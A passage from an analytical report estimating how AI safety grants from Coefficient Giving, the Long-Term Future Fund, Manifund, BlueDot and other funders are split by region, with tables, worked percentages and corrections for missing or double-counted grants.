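| Award | Recipient | Recipient's country | Does the currency match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHF 45,165 | Swiss AI Safety Summer Camp | Switzerland | Yes |
| €390,528 | Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a think tank | Germany | Yes |
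| €720,000 | Longview Philanthropy | United Kingdom | No |
| £563,600 | London Initiative for Safe AI | United Kingdom | Yes |
| £709,496 | ML4Good | Unconfirmed | Doubtful |
| $1,000,000 | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Germany | No |
| $130,000 | ETH Zürich | Switzerland | No |

Open Philanthropy explains that Longview's grant was for work with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD is in Paris, which may be why the award was in euros. ML4Good is harder to classify because it is generally known as a programme that began in France, but Good Ventures records the larger grant to ML4Good in sterling. A British charity may receive the money, or ML4Good may have a British bank account.

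A grant's currency is a poor guide to its location. The grants to ELLIS, ETH Zürich and Training for Good are listed in dollars, so a search for euros and Swiss francs would have missed them. Some grants for work abroad also go through an American payee. Longterm Wiki, a site that copies Coefficient's records, has an entry titled *ETH Zurich Foundation (USA) — Machine Learning Research Support*. It describes a $25,000 grant from 2023 that let two Zurich researchers run a competition on detecting Trojans, so the work was Swiss even though the payee is legally based in the United States.

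### The grants outside the two countries

The table lists the grants found in these records that went, or may have gone, outside the United States and United Kingdom and that could date from 2025 or 2026.

| Recipient | Country or region | Amount | Date | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew University of Jerusalem, AI governance lab | Israel | $2,725,000 | April 2025 | Good Ventures |
| ML4Good, bootcamps | Probably continental Europe | $954,911 | June 2025 | Good Ventures |
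| Training for Good, EU fellowship | Continental Europe (region served) | $461,069 | January 2025 | Good Ventures |
| University of Waterloo and Carleton University | Canada | $412,500 | Announced December 2025 | University of Waterloo |
| Successif, AI safety management consulting | Possibly continental Europe | $227,000 | June 2025 | Good Ventures |
| ML4Good, bootcamps | Probably continental Europe | $140,382 | January 2025 | Open Philanthropy |
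| ETH Zürich, attacks on AI systems | Switzerland | $20,000 | June 2025 | Good Ventures |
| Mila, AI safety research | Canada | $2,000,000 | Uncertain | Open Philanthropy |
| Talos Network, careers in European AI policy | Continental Europe (region served) | $1,493,840 | After July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Germany | $1,000,000 | Announced December 2025 or later | ELLIS Institute |
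| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, website on AI risks | Spain or Latin America | $212,510 | Uncertain | Open Philanthropy |
| ETH Zürich, benchmark | Switzerland | $130,000 | Uncertain | Open Philanthropy |
| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, policy work | EU and Latin America (region served) | $110,000 | Uncertain | Open Philanthropy |

No grant in the table has a confirmed 2026 date. The ELLIS grant is the most likely to be from 2026, and if it is, it makes up 0.3% of what the two funds had listed for that year.

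The first seven rows are 2025 grants. Their regional totals are lower bounds, because unidentified grants can only raise them. For continental Europe, the total is $20,000 if it includes only grants whose place of work is certain, since ETH Zürich's is the only one. Including ML4Good, Training for Good and Successif brings it to $1.80 million, or 0.44%. The larger figure is more useful, but it would not be a true lower bound if one of those three works mainly outside continental Europe.

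Even if all the European grants of uncertain date were made in 2025, along with both grants to the Observatorio, Europe's total would be only $4.75 million, or 1.2%. The University of Oxford alone received more, $5.42 million, for its AI governance initiative.

The Hebrew University and the two Canadian universities received $3.14 million, or 0.77% of the total. Including the grant to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, would raise the share to 1.3% if that grant dates from 2025. The bound for Canada has a small weakness because the information on the Waterloo grant comes from the recipient's announcement. If Coefficient's database omits the grant, the numerator includes it but the denominator doesn't.

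The only one of these grants that clearly mentions Latin America is the Observatorio's $110,000 for policy research and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America. Open Philanthropy doesn't say how the money is split between the two regions, so Latin America's share could be anything up to the full amount, which would be 0.03% of the 2025 total. The table has no grants for Asia or Africa, but this is weak evidence that none exist, because the grants found outside the two lists were found mainly through European and Canadian recipients.

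The amounts are slightly uncertain because sources differ. Good Ventures lists the Good Ancestors grant at $522,036, and Open Philanthropy lists it at $580,236. For Global Shield, which does advocacy on catastrophic risks, Good Ventures lists $2.17 million and Open Philanthropy $2.32 million. The largest gap is for Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* records one grant of $1,843,463, but Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* records two totalling $2,123,463.

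Good Ventures' figure is 6% to 13% lower in all three cases, possibly because other donors paid the rest. In its call for AI governance projects, Coefficient Giving says that more than 20 other philanthropists have asked to hear about grants it recommends. If the Good Ventures amounts for ML4Good's larger grant, Successif and ETH Zürich were all 13% too low, Europe's share would rise from 0.44% to 0.49%.

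### If the other grants resembled these

The 45 grants from the two lists allow a rough estimate for the whole year. About $87.9 million of their $98.0 million total (90%) went to recipients generally known as American or British. Continental Europe received 1.8%, including probable cases, and Israel received 2.8%. The remaining 5.7% went to four recipients that are hard to assign to a country: Global Shield, the research group Timaeus, the PIBBSS summer fellowship and a hackathon.

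If the other 187 grants were distributed the same way, continental Europe would have received about $7.5 million in 2025, four times the amount found. Scaling by the number of grants instead of dollars gives a somewhat higher estimate. Five of the 45 grants are European, which implies about 26 in the full year, and at the same average size they would total $9.3 million, or 2.3%. Israel's share of the money would imply $11.4 million, but that estimate is based on a single grant.

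The method gives an estimate of zero for Asia and Africa, but a zero from a sample of 45 grants is not very informative. If 13 of the 232 grants had gone to Africa, a random sample of 45 would still miss all of them about one time in 18. At the average size of the five European grants, those 13 would total $4.7 million, more than the sample's total for continental Europe.

The 45 grants aren't a random sample. They all seem to date from the first half of the year, so they can't show a change of strategy in the second. The funder also adds grants to its records late. Manifund saw the counts rise as back-dated grants appeared, and foreign grants may not appear as quickly as American ones. Open Philanthropy has said it must complete legal checks before it pays, and these could take longer for an unfamiliar foreign charity.

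The three largest grants also make up 46% of the money in the sample, and BlueDot's $25.6 million makes up 26%. Without BlueDot, Europe's share of the sample rises from 1.8% to 2.5%. An estimate of 1% to 3% for Europe's share of the 2025 money seems reasonable, but the sample does not rule out a figure outside that range.

Applying the estimate to 2026 would be even riskier, because the average listed grant rose from $1.8 million in 2025 to $3.3 million in 2026. If European groups kept receiving grants of a few hundred thousand dollars, their share of the funding would fall. The 2026 average may fall somewhat once Coefficient publishes more of that year's small grants.

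### Universities, policy organisations and training programmes

The regional pattern differs by type of recipient. In the table below, "training" covers fellowships, bootcamps and similar programmes outside universities, plus Successif's management consulting. "Other" covers research organisations, events and general field-building.

| Type | Grants | Total | US and UK | Continental Europe | Israel | Hard to place |
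|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 14 | $21.7m | $18.9m | $0.02m | $2.7m | $0 |
| Policy organisations | 7 | $18.7m | $16.4m | $0 | $0 | $2.3m |
| Training | 11 | $31.0m | $27.6m | $1.8m | $0 | $1.7m |
| Other | 13 | $26.6m | $25.0m | $0 | $0 | $1.6m |

Almost all of continental Europe's money is in the training category. Excluding BlueDot's grant, the four European training grants make up a third of the sample's training money, or 15% if a $6.65 million field-building grant to FAR AI is also counted as training. Either way, Europe receives a far larger share of the money in training than in the other three categories.

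Training grants may not build up research where the training takes place, because graduates can leave. A bootcamp in France that prepares people for jobs in London or San Francisco counts as European by place of work, although the research it leads to will happen elsewhere. The Training for Good and Talos grants, by contrast, fund training for careers in European policy.

The figures understate continental Europe's share of university and institute money because the sample omits a $1 million grant to ELLIS to support a new research group and the larger of ETH Zürich's two small project grants. Adding both would raise that share from 0.1% to about 5%.

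Even so, these sums are small next to Coefficient's technical research budget. MATS, a research training programme that places fellows with Coefficient, puts the technical team's 2025 grants at over $150 million on its page *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. The ELLIS grant would be less than 0.7% of that.

Europe's absence is most surprising among policy organisations, given that the EU has its own AI law. The sample includes $8.3 million for the Center for a New American Security in Washington and $6.2 million in three grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, but nothing for a policy institute in Brussels, Paris or Berlin. Seven grants are too few to show that Coefficient avoids such institutes, and it has previously funded at least one, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, for reports on AI talent and the chip supply chain.

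Counting grants by subject instead of recipient would move all of Israel's share from universities to policy, because the Hebrew University's money is for a governance lab.

### How one large grant moves every percentage

In September 2025, Coefficient recommended $28,675,000 over three years to FAR AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. The grant falls outside the sample. Adding it would lower the percentage for any region that received none of it, so a change in a region's percentage may have little to do with that region.

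| | 45 grants | With FAR AI's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $98.0m | $126.7m |
| Continental Europe, amount | $1.80m | $1.80m |
| Continental Europe, share of money | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Israel, amount | $2.73m | $2.73m |
| Israel, share of money | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Continental Europe, share of grants | 11.1% | 10.9% |

Europe's share of the money falls by more than a fifth, though no European group has lost any funding. Its share of the number of grants barely changes. Spreading large awards over the years they cover would make the fall smaller, since FAR AI's grant works out at $9.6 million a year. But smaller foreign grants would have to be spread out too, and ML4Good's larger award also covers two years.

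An even larger grant is missing from the public list for 2026. Manifund describes $160 million to Resolution as Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. Including it would cut the 2026 share by more than a third for any region that received none of it. Comparisons between years therefore need dollar amounts as well as percentages.

### What Coefficient has said about location

Coefficient doesn't restrict its open calls to particular countries. Anyone may apply to the AI governance call, whether independently or from a university, nonprofit or company. The call welcomes applicants from around the world, according to *Request for Proposals*, a summary on an effective altruism website. An earlier version of the call included a warning that law or policy might limit some awards, but didn't list any countries. The capacity-building call, which pays for training and mentorship among other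 things, is open to organisations and individuals.

Being allowed to apply may not help much, however, because Coefficient usually finds its grants through its own research rather than through applications, according to Manifund. A group in Nairobi or Jakarta would then depend on a grantmaker having heard of it, much as a group applying to SFF depends on an enthusiastic evaluator.

Open Philanthropy's post *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which covers grants up to 2020, comes closest to making a regional argument. Open Philanthropy wrote that it didn't know whether tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation.

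The post explains why this kind of doubt counts heavily against a grant. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing has an expected value of 40 units. If the chance of doing nothing is instead 40%, with a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20 units, so each unit of expected benefit costs twice as much.

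That reasoning could have made the funder cautious about European regulatory advocacy, but it applied equally to American regulation, so it can't explain why American policy groups receive so much more. The funder's views have probably also changed. It has since paid Good Ancestors to advocate policies against catastrophic risks in Australia, and the Talos Network to prepare people for work on European AI policy. The grant descriptions name the region but don't explain why the funder chose it.

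## Small grants to individuals and new projects

Public records rarely show which country a small grant went to, because most small grants go to individuals or to projects too new to have their own charity. The best historical sample comes from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. Only eight of their public descriptions name a place outside the United States and United Kingdom, and about 90% of the money went to grants with no listed location. Manifund lists its grants individually. BlueDot Impact, which makes far more grants than LTFF or Manifund, publishes totals with no breakdown by country.

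The counts, sums and percentages here are own calculations, apart from the totals that funders publish themselves.

### The LTFF's grants from 2022 and early 2023

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the money paid out at $12.16 million. Its table lists 261 awards, each with a short description, an amount and a month. Another 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to report on their grants publicly. A further 14 grants are missing from the table for no stated reason.

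| What the public description contains | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A place outside the US and UK | 8 | 2.4% | $329,127 | 2.7% |
| Only "EU" or "European" | 2 | 0.6% | $96,550 | 0.8% |
| No place, but an organisation with a known country | 1 | 0.3% | $134,532 | 1.1% |
| An American or British place or institution | 23 | 7.0% | $0.70m | 5.8% |
| No place | 227 | 69.4% | $8.77m | 72.1% |
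| No public description, at the grantee's request | 52 | 15.9% | $1.41m | 11.6% |
| Missing from the table | 14 | 4.3% | $0.72m | 5.9% |

The figure for missing money is what remains after subtracting the other rows. It is approximate because the table includes at least $230,840 that the fund had approved but not yet paid.

The largest of the eight grants was $110,000 for a summer school in Prague. Two grants to build the AI safety community in Canada totaled $104,000. The other five funded a workshop in Japan ($72,827), outreach in France ($24,800), university groups in Sweden ($10,000), six months of study and research in Buenos Aires ($6,000) and attendance at a biological weapons meeting in Geneva ($1,500).

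Continental Europe received at least $146,300, or 1.2% of the money. Adding the two grants with "EU" or "European" in their descriptions and the one to CHERI, a Swiss group, raises that to $377,382, or 3.1%. Asia's identified share is 0.6%, Latin America's is 0.05%, and no description names a place in Africa. The true shares could be very different because the location of $10.9 million in grants is unknown. In theory, any one of the four regions could have received most of the fund's money.

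Looking up grantees by name would place some of the rest. For example, Vanessa Kosoy received $100,000 for two years of alignment research. She is generally known to work in Israel, but the grant description doesn't mention it. Adding her grant would almost double the total for "other countries". However, 69 of the 261 awards went to "Anonymous". Together with the 52 unreported grantees, that leaves 37% of the grants impossible to look up. One anonymous award was $250,000 for a large conference, equal to three-quarters of all the money with a named place outside the two countries.

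Requests for privacy seem to have become more common. In the round before this one, 2 of 34 grantees (6%) asked for their grants not to be reported publicly (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*, 2021), compared with 16% in the later sample.

Even a grant description that names a place can mislead about who received the money. Conjecture, an AI company in London, organized the Japanese workshop with the Japanese company Araya. About half of the roughly 40 invitees were Japanese AI researchers, and the others were alignment researchers from the United States and Britain. The grant counts as Asian when classified by region served, but the team that received it was mostly British.

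Caleb Parikh, the fund manager who assessed this grant, knew of very little AI safety outreach to strong academic communities in Asia and wanted more. He found the Japanese guests harder to judge than the Western ones because he didn't know the Japanese AI scene well. A manager who knew Tokyo's laboratories might have found a local team to fund directly. Parikh cut his estimate of the grant's cost-effectiveness to about a quarter of its original value, mainly because he had doubts about Conjecture's leadership and thought the company might have paid for the workshop anyway. Bergal and colleagues add that some of the Japanese guests were later thinking of starting an alignment organisation.

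The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, can't yet fill these gaps. According to Manifund, it had published no grants by 1 November 2026, though it promised a first quarterly report before the end of the year. The LTFF's outgoing managers partly blamed the closure on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work. Several of them plan to continue part-time at other funders, so future grants to individuals may be spread over more lists.

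### Why people are harder to place than organisations

Grants to individuals and small teams are harder to assign to a country than grants to charities, which have a registered seat and usually a website with a staff page. An individual may apply from Warsaw, work in London for three months and finish the project in Berkeley, and the members of a small team may never work in the same city. One grant of $167,480 went to four researchers who had met through the MATS training programme, and the grant description does not include a location for any of them.

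The fund probably knows more about where its grantees work than it publishes. Its managers commonly set a stipend by starting from about 70% of what the person would earn in industry in the place where they plan to work. Adding a country column might therefore take little new research, although the fund would have to leave it blank for people who want privacy.

This way of setting stipends also gives low-cost regions a smaller share of the money than of the grants. The grantee in Buenos Aires received $6,000 for six months of full-time work, or $1,000 a month. Another grantee received $50,000 for six months of learning technical AI safety skills, or more than $8,300 a month. Experience and the applicants' own budgets may explain part of the gap. But Bergal and colleagues say that managers are more willing to lower a request that seems too high than to raise one that seems too low, so they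 will tend not to increase a modest budget from an applicant in a cheap city.

If a fund supports ten people in Buenos Aires and ten in London at those two rates, Argentina gets half of the grants but 11% of the money. The share of grants better reflects how many people the fund supports in each country, while the share of money better reflects how much it spends there.

### Grants that pay for a move

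Some small grants pay for people to leave their own region. The LTFF paid $32,000 for four months of research in London and $16,000 for a programme of study that included a visit to Berkeley. An anonymous grantee received $1,600 to attend a conference and meet people at "an EA hub", a description that includes neither the starting point nor the destination. The fund also gave $316,000 to MATS, whose scholars could have come from anywhere and then worked with their mentors in a shared office in Berkeley.

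For such grants, it helps to record both the place of work and the person's *origin*, the country where they lived when they applied. Origin can differ from nationality. An Indian citizen who has lived in California for ten years, for example, hasn't moved from India for the grant.

In an invented example, a funder makes ten grants of $20,000 each. Seven recipients live and work in the United States, and two live and work in Germany. The tenth grant pays for a researcher from Bangalore to spend six months in Berkeley.

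| | By origin | By place of work |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 80% |
| Continental Europe | 20% | 20% |
| Asia | 10% | 0% |

The researcher's $20,000 appears in both the origin column and the place-of-work column, so adding Asia's 10% to the American 80% would count it twice. The origin column shows who gets a chance to enter the field, and the place-of-work column shows where the stipend is spent and where the researcher makes contacts. Neither shows whether the researcher goes home afterwards, which matters most to anyone hoping for a research group in Bangalore.

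BlueDot now runs programmes of this kind on a larger scale. Its eight-week Deep Field Fellowship in San Francisco covers flights, housing and food, according to BlueDot's *Programs*. Another programme brings would-be founders to the city for five days, pays all their expenses and offers up to $200,000 in funding. A participant from Nairobi would count as African by origin, but nearly all the money for their stay would be spent in the United States.

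### Manifund's grants in 2025 and 2026

Donors gave $7.05 million to about 167 projects through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Part of this goes through regrantors, people with their own budgets who choose grants independently. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists all 146 grants they made in the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026, worth $2.0 million in total. Eight have a title or project summary that connects the recipient or activity to a place outside the United States and United Kingdom. The table omits one of the eight, a $400 grant against the culling of male chicks in the Asia-Pacific region, because it concerns animal welfare.

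| Region | Projects | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | Lyptus Research; travel to a New Zealand conference | 4 | 2.7% | $155,000 | 7.8% |
| Asia | Poster at a Tokyo conference; travel from China to a conference | 2 | 1.4% | $1,102 | 0.06% |
| Continental Europe | Safe AI Germany | 1 | 0.7% | $5,000 | 0.25% |

No identifiable grants went to Africa or Latin America. The three grants for Asia and continental Europe make up 2.1% of the grants but only 0.3% of the money, since the two Asian ones were travel grants of about $500 to $600. Australia and New Zealand have a larger share of the money than of the grants because Lyptus, a research group in Sydney, received $150,000.

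The count for Asia is also generous. The person with the poster in Tokyo may live elsewhere, and the traveller from China received a grant to attend a conference whose location isn't in the title. If grants are counted by place of work, Asia may have received nothing.

Several regrantors often support the same project, so counting grants counts some projects more than once. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, received $365,000 from five regrantors and so appears as five grants. Counting projects instead would raise the share of a region whose projects each have a single backer.

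In other grant titles, the country is the subject of the work rather than its location. Regrantors gave $12,000 to an exchange on AI governance with a focus on China and $10,000 to a campaign for a treaty between the United States and China. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* lists a separate set of small grants on the platform, including a pending $19,650 for a public monitor of China's AI registry. Someone could run that monitor from any country with internet access.

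Tax records make the geographic spread look even narrower. Kindora's *Manifold for Charity*, a summary of the tax filings of Manifund's charity, shows only recipients with American addresses. One is a fiscal sponsor in Towson, Maryland, which received $12,500 to support Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, the Spanish-speaking group that also appears in Open Philanthropy's records. American public charities report foreign grants on a separate schedule, which the summary may omit. It therefore can't prove that Manifund's money stays in the United States.

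Manifund argues that any grantmaker's view is limited by personal networks, location and expertise, so more regrantors would find more good projects. One regrantor, Joel Becker, supplied all $150,000 of the Lyptus grants, and he wrote that his colleagues had heavily influenced his view of the team. Without him, the share of the money in the table going outside the United States and United Kingdom would have been 0.6% instead of 8.1%.

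The number of grants may also matter, even when the sums are tiny. Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000 in 2023 to help start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's $160 million grant. If small first grants often lead to large later ones, a region that gets few of them now may have few organisations ready for large grants in five years. Manifund chose Timaeus as a success story while raising money for its next round, so this example can't establish how often small grants lead to large ones.

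### BlueDot's 1,276 grants

By 1 November 2026, BlueDot had reported 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million through two programmes, nearly all of it from 2026. Most were Rapid Grants, which pay for things like computing power, travel and events. The rest were Career Transition Grants, which support people while they move into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity.

| Programme | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money | Average |
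|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Grants | 1,181 | 92.6% | $3.50m | 38.2% | $2,962 |
| Career Transition Grants | 95 | 7.4% | $5.65m | 61.8% | $59,489 |

A region could have a much larger share of the grants than of the money, or the reverse. For example, if Africa had received a tenth of the Rapid Grants, at the average size, and no Career Transition Grants, it would have 9.2% of the grants and 3.8% of the money.

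The published totals do not break down the $9.15 million by country. BlueDot's browsable list of grantees would be the place to start, but Manifund found only 851 entries in it, worth $2.09 million. Identifying the country of every entry would cover two-thirds of the grants but less than a quarter of the money.

The totals also change quickly. Later in November, BlueDot's *Grants* listed 1,359 Rapid Grants worth $4.3 million and 84 Career Transition Grants worth $5.3 million. The number of Career Transition Grants had fallen since the start of the month. BlueDot doesn't explain why, but some awards may have been cancelled or moved to another programme. *Grants* also included two programmes missing from the earlier count, one with $1.5 million in 19 grants to start new projects or organisations and the other with $803,000 in 11 grants to journalists and other writers and creators. Together,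 the four programmes had awarded about $11.9 million.

BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including ten in Africa and nine in Asia. The list includes India and China, which together have more than half of Asia's people. BlueDot's wording restricts where the money goes, not the applicant's nationality, so a researcher from India may be easier to fund in Berkeley than in Bangalore. In a count by place of work, the legal obstacle in India would then increase the American share.

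Where small grants go also depends on who knows about them. BlueDot tells applicants on its *Rapid Grants* page that they are more likely to succeed if they have taken or taught a BlueDot course, or are active in the AI safety or biosecurity community. Most of the programme's first 77 grants, worth a little over $50,000 in total, went to course participants and facilitators, according to BlueDot. The majority paid for computing power and access to AI models, typically a few hundred dollars each. Such a grant counts towards the country where the participant works, even if an American cloud company receives the money. BlueDot says it has paid for community events "in multiple countries" but doesn't name them on the page.

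### Counting regranted money once

Coefficient Giving supplied part of the money BlueDot gives away. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* dates Coefficient's $25.65 million grant to June 2025, before BlueDot moved to San Francisco. A count by recipient location therefore assigns the whole amount to Britain, even though BlueDot's own grants may go almost anywhere.

Adding Coefficient's record to BlueDot's gives $34.80 million, but if BlueDot financed all its grants from Coefficient's money, that total counts $9.15 million twice and donors put in only $25.65 million. Subtracting BlueDot's grants from the amount it received, and counting them where the final recipients work, avoids the double counting. The table shows the effect if a fifth of the $9.15 million went to continental Europe. That fifth is invented because the real share isn't public.

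| | Coefficient's record only | Both records added | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed with BlueDot | $25.65m | $25.65m | $16.50m |
| Onward grants to continental Europe | Not visible | $1.83m | $1.83m |
| Onward grants elsewhere | Not visible | $7.32m | $7.32m |
| Total | $25.65m | $34.80m | $25.65m |
| Continental Europe's share | 0% | 5.3% | 7.1% |

Double counting makes Europe's share too small here, because it inflates the total while leaving the full first grant in Britain.

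BlueDot has donors besides Coefficient. Its chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71 million in total. If *C* is Coefficient's grant, *G* is BlueDot's onward giving and *f* is the fraction of *G* that came out of *C*, the combined total without double counting is *C* + (1 − *f*)*G*. That could be from $25.65 million to $34.80 million. If BlueDot drew on all its money in proportion, *f* would be 36% and the total about $31.5 million. The true fraction may be higher, because Coefficient also transferred its career-transition programme to BlueDot in September 2026, with a further grant to support it.

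The LTFF figure needs the same correction, because Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. If that proportion held for the whole sample, about $5.5 million of the $12.16 million also appears in Open Philanthropy's records. For 2024, Grantable's *Effective Ventures Foundation Usa Inc* lists $4.84 million from Good Ventures to the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund together, but doesn't show how much went to each. Manifund's charity has also given the LTFF $106,000, according to Kindora.

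The same dollar can even appear three times. The LTFF is spending about $2.8 million of its remaining money, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. If Coefficient originally gave one of those dollars, it may appear in Coefficient's list, in the LTFF's contribution to the round and in the final grant.

The safest way to count Coefficient's own giving by region is to keep the $25.65 million under Britain and list BlueDot's $9.15 million separately, with no region assigned. If a fifth of the BlueDot money went to continental Europe, that would be $1.83 million, about as much as all the probable European grants in Coefficient's checkable records for 2025.

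## Grants missing from the public databases

The public lists omit some of the largest grants in the field. In autumn 2026, Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's database was missing three grants, worth at least $240 million, that Coefficient had already announced. The database listed only $287 million for the whole year. All three recipients work mainly in the United States, so including these grants lowers every other region's share.

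Counting the unpublished grants of smaller funders could raise the figures for Asia and continental Europe. Astralis, which favours both regions, may have given them several times as much as the published records show for 2025. But these funders don't give enough to outweigh the American and British total.

The sums, percentages and scenarios below are own calculations unless a source is named.

### Coefficient Giving's missing grants

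All three grants appear in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a September post about making larger grants more quickly.

| Recipient | Amount | Terms | Place of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160m | $108m, plus $52m that depends on hiring and computing needs | Mainly Berkeley |
| Redwood Research | More than $70m | Over two years | Generally known as Berkeley |
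| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | $10m | Initial grant | United States |

Resolution, originally called Sequent, does theoretical and experimental research on AI safety. Its founders come from Timaeus and the British government's AI Security Institute. Resolution plans a large office in Berkeley, with other researchers working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. If most of the team is in Berkeley, counting by place of work assigns the whole grant to the United States, even though the remote staff could receive a lot of money. If a tenth of the $108 million grant paid for people in Melbourne, Australia would get $10.8 million, more than three times the combined total for Israel and Canada in Coefficient's checkable 2025 records.

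Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* also mentions a small budget for regranting. Some of that money may go abroad, but Resolution hasn't published the budget's size.

Redwood studies ways to keep AI systems under control even when they can't be trusted. The size of its grant is less clear than its location. Stan (2026) puts it at $36 million in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That is about half of Coefficient's figure, so it could be one year's funding or a separate grant. If $36 million is right, the three missing grants total $206 million instead of $240 million.

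*Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes the mathematical institute as US-based. It could easily be mistaken for a Canadian one because its scientific director, Jacob Tsimerman, is a professor at the University of Toronto. The institute will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the Bay Area for a semester. Some may come from other countries, which would affect a count by researchers' origin but not one by place of work.

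The same post announces $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Manifund doesn't list this grant as missing, so the database may already include it. Epoch is generally known for employing people remotely in several countries, so its funding is harder to assign to one country than that of the other three. If a quarter of the money paid for staff in continental Europe, they would account for $17 million, far more than all the European grants identified so far in Coefficient's records.

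Adding the three missing grants raises Coefficient's known total for 2026 from $286.9 million to at least $526.9 million, so the database omitted about 46% of the known total. If $5 million of the listed money had gone to continental Europe, that would be 1.7% of the listed grants but 0.9% of the larger total.

According to its monthly figures, Coefficient committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026 alone. Even if every 2026 grant on its two lists dated from August, at least $65 million of that month's commitments would still have been missing from the lists at the start of November.

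The gap for 2025 looks smaller. Coefficient's $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding is $26.7 million more than the total on its AI fund's list. The true gap could be larger, because the list probably includes policy grants too. It could also be smaller, because Coefficient files some fieldbuilding grants under catastrophic risks. If $26.7 million were missing and all of it had gone to continental Europe, the region's share of the 2025 money would be 6.5% instead of 0.4%.

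Some grants that Coefficient influences may never enter its database. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's staff say that, in addition to the $1 billion from Good Ventures, they expect to direct money from dozens of other funders they advise, some of whom could give billions. If those funders pay recipients directly, the grants may appear only in the recipients' accounts.

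### Grants that appear late or change year

Coefficient adds some grants to its database late and back-dates them, so its yearly totals keep changing. In the first half of October 2026, for example, Manifund saw the 2026 list for Coefficient's catastrophic risks fund grow from 12 grants worth $45.1 million to 13 worth $46.3 million.

Totals can also fall. Two weeks earlier, $12.0 million had dropped off the same fund's 2025 list. That is almost seven times the $1.80 million that probably went to continental Europe in the 2025 Coefficient records that can be checked.

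In a hypothetical example, Coefficient lists a $2 million grant to a Paris group under December 2025, then changes the date to January 2026. Continental Europe's share of the 2025 money would fall from 0.9% to 0.4%, although the group would still get the same amount. If Coefficient instead moved the grant to a category outside AI, it would not count toward any year's total.

Comparing the 2025 and 2026 lists in November 2026 is misleading because Coefficient has had much longer to fill in the 2025 list. A fairer comparison would use copies saved the same length of time after each year ended.

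The Long-Term Future Fund's database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million since 2017, while EA Funds' own payout chart shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million, so about 14% of the money is missing from the database. Recipients probably asked to keep some of the missing grants private. Most of the missing money dates from before 2025. The two sources agree exactly for 2025, but for 2026 the chart shows $1.52 million and the database $0.69 million. The database figure for 2026 was $0.3 million two weeks earlier, before EA Funds added seven back-dated grants.

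### Money raised, committed and paid

Announcements often give amounts that recipients haven't received. A fund raises money when donors give or promise it, commits money when it promises a grant, and pays when it transfers the money. Some funders also count gifts that they only recommended to other donors.

| Funder | Reported amount | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Astralis, first 18 months | More than $30m | Raised and "deployed" |
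| Astralis, 2026 up to August | More than $60m | "Mobilised" |
| Astralis with Macroscopic, call for proposals | About $10m | Planned |
| GTR foundation | €50m over three to seven years | Founder's commitment to the fund |
| Macroscopic, 2026 | Up to $100m | Ceiling for all its causes |
| Longview, 2025 | More than $60m | Directed to recipients, mostly through advice to donors |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, since 2023 | More than $30m | Raised |

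The first row is the closest to money paid, but "deployed" could include later instalments of multi-year grants. The second row may include donations that Astralis arranged but never handled. Those donations could appear in two records if the donor also reports them.

By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes but paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report cited by Manifund. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes the safety of AI models. Without a list of those grants, nobody can tell which countries they go to.

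### Astralis

Astralis's staff work remotely in Britain, Sweden and the United States. The foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or governments.

The Astralis Foundation said in an early job posting that it expected first-year funding of $15 million to $45 million. It has since reported raising and deploying more than $30 million in its first 18 months, about $20 million a year, which is in the lower half of that range. By August 2026, according to a posting that Manifund found, Astralis had mobilised more than $60 million of the roughly $100 million it planned for that year. Its target for 2027 was $100 million in grants.

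Its named grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub, the Simon Institute in Geneva, and the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI. The EU team counts as European if its staff work in Europe, but a count by legal seat would probably put that grant in the United States, since the Institute for Law & AI is generally known as American.

Astralis hasn't published the amounts, but its grants mean the other funders' records understate the money reaching Asia and probably Europe. SFF has also funded the Singapore hub and the Simon Institute, but that money came from different donors than Astralis's.

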